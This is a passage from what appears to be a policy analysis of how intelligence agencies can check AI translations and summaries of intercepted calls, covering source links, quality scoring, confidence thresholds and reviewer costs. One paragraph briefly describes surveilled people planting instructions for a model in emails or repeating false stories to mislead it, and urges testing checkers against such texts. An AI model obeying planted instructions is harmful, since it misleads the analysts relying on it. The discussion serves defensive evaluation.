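> Machine transcript and machine translation. No linguist has heard the recording.

McMahon's objection still applies, because an analyst can't write this label without knowing what happened earlier. Software would have to record what happened at each stage and pass that record on. ODNI already has a technical specification for machine-readable source citations, which is intended partly to make intelligence more traceable. Agencies could perhaps extend it to record which steps a model performed.

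### Links from a summary to its source

Rules and labels can prompt a reviewer to look at the source, and software can make that quicker. The software links each sentence of a summary to the transcript passage it came from, so a reader can click on the sentence to see the passage or hear that part of the recording. A separate check estimates whether the passage supports the sentence.

That last check matters because readers can mistake a link for proof. In the *SMARTBOOK* experiment, nearly every sentence had a citation, but the cited passages often did not fully support it. Palmieri and colleagues found a 4% end-to-end hallucination rate in a system that based its answers on retrieved documents, so retrieval does not remove the problem either.

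Source links don't help find omissions. For intercepts, the links have to lead to the audio, not just to an English translation, and someone who knows the language has to listen to it.

### Estimates of translation quality and second models

Some software can score a translation without comparing it to a correct version. Developers train a model on translations that people have scored. Given a new sentence and its translation, the model predicts the score a person would give. An agency can send the lowest-scoring translations to linguists first. Papi and colleagues used this kind of software to compare speech translation systems.

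These scores are better at finding garbled sentences than small, important changes. "When the road opens" is a fluent and often correct translation of "wenn die Straße öffnet", so it could score very well even if the man meant "if". The method also doesn't detect transcription errors. If the recognizer missed "vielleicht", the translation will match the faulty transcript.

A second model can look for specific errors instead of giving one overall score. For example, a reviewer might have it list every hedge in the transcript and check that each one appears in the gist. The judge model in the paraphrasing experiments did a similar job well, but it compared English with English, and checking an intercept usually means comparing text in two languages.

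Two models may also miss the same thing, as they often did in *Humanity's First Exam*. More seriously, people who suspect they are under surveillance may try to mislead the software, for example by putting instructions for a model into an email or repeating a false story in several messages. Palmieri and colleagues found that developers had tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only under benign conditions, even though threats of this kind had been documented. An agency that relies on a checker should therefore test it on texts written to fool it.

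NSA supports research on automatic summaries through the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, its partnership with North Carolina State University. Since 2022, participants in the laboratory's summer conferences have worked toward software that would assemble daily reports tailored to each analyst's interests. They have also studied how to evaluate summaries. Tailoring makes omissions harder to judge because analysts need different facts from the same call, so their summaries can't all be checked against a single reference summary.

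### Leaving doubtful passages to linguists

A model can also leave low-confidence passages untranslated. The software estimates confidence in each passage, marks any that fall below a threshold as unclear, and sends them to a linguist with the matching parts of the recording.

Suppose a model translates 100 passages and assigns 98% confidence to 60 of them, 90% to 25 and 60% to 15. If these figures are well calibrated, it makes 9.7 errors on average. The next table shows the effect of two confidence thresholds, assuming linguists correct every passage they receive.

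| Threshold | Passages sent to linguists | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 80% | 15 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 40 | 8.5 | 1.2 |

With the lower threshold, linguists review 15% of the passages and correct about 62% of the errors. That is a good use of their time, but it depends on the model's confidence scores being well calibrated. If the model overstates its confidence at 85% for the 15 worst passages, a threshold of 80% leaves the linguists with no passages to review.

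The right threshold depends on what an error would cost. Let p be the model's confidence, c the cost of a check and L the cost of an uncorrected error. A check is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × L > c

which means that the threshold should be 1 − c/L. If an error costs as much as 20 checks, linguists should see everything below 95%. If an error could send armed personnel onto a Chinese ship, L might equal 100,000 checks and the threshold would be 99.999%. No model can support such a figure, so a person should check every passage on which an operation like that depends.

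Routing only doubtful passages to linguists can also cause errors and delays. A linguist who hears only 20 doubtful seconds will miss the speaker's remark ten minutes later that his cousin is always wrong. The next model in the pipeline may also omit the "[unclear]" marker from its summary. And a model will mark more passages in languages it handles badly, which often have the fewest linguists, so Uzbek calls could wait days for review while Spanish ones go straight through.

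### What the checking would cost

Officials who favor rapid adoption object that checking removes the gain in speed. They can cite ICD 203, which requires analysis to reach readers in time for them to act on it. They would be right if someone had to replay every call. In the earlier invented example, an agency collects 10,000 calls a day. At ten minutes each, listening to them all would take about 1,667 hours, or a full working day for 208 linguists.

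An agency doesn't need to check a gist that nobody uses. Replaying the 109 calls that the model flagged in that example would take about 18 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs about $1,800 a day, compared with $167,000 for all the calls. Writing up the corrections would add to the cost, but the agency would still keep most of the benefit of having a model go through every call.

The linguists in the example had time for 500 calls, so after the flagged calls they could review 391 that the model did not flag. The model misses one important call each day, and if the linguists chose the 391 at random, they would find that day's missed call only about once every 25 days. These checks would catch few of the missed calls, but over a year they would give the agency a rough idea of how many important calls the model misses.

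The objection is strongest for a single urgent call. Replaying it takes ten minutes, but finding a speaker of the dialect at three in the morning may take hours, and a warning about an attack can't wait that long. ICD 206 already lets agencies send urgent products first and add the sourcing later. They could likewise send a machine translation labeled to show that no linguist has heard the call, then issue a correction as soon as one has. That is probably better than delaying a warning, but a commander deciding whether to fire on or board something would still have to weigh the danger of delay against the danger of acting on an unchecked translation.
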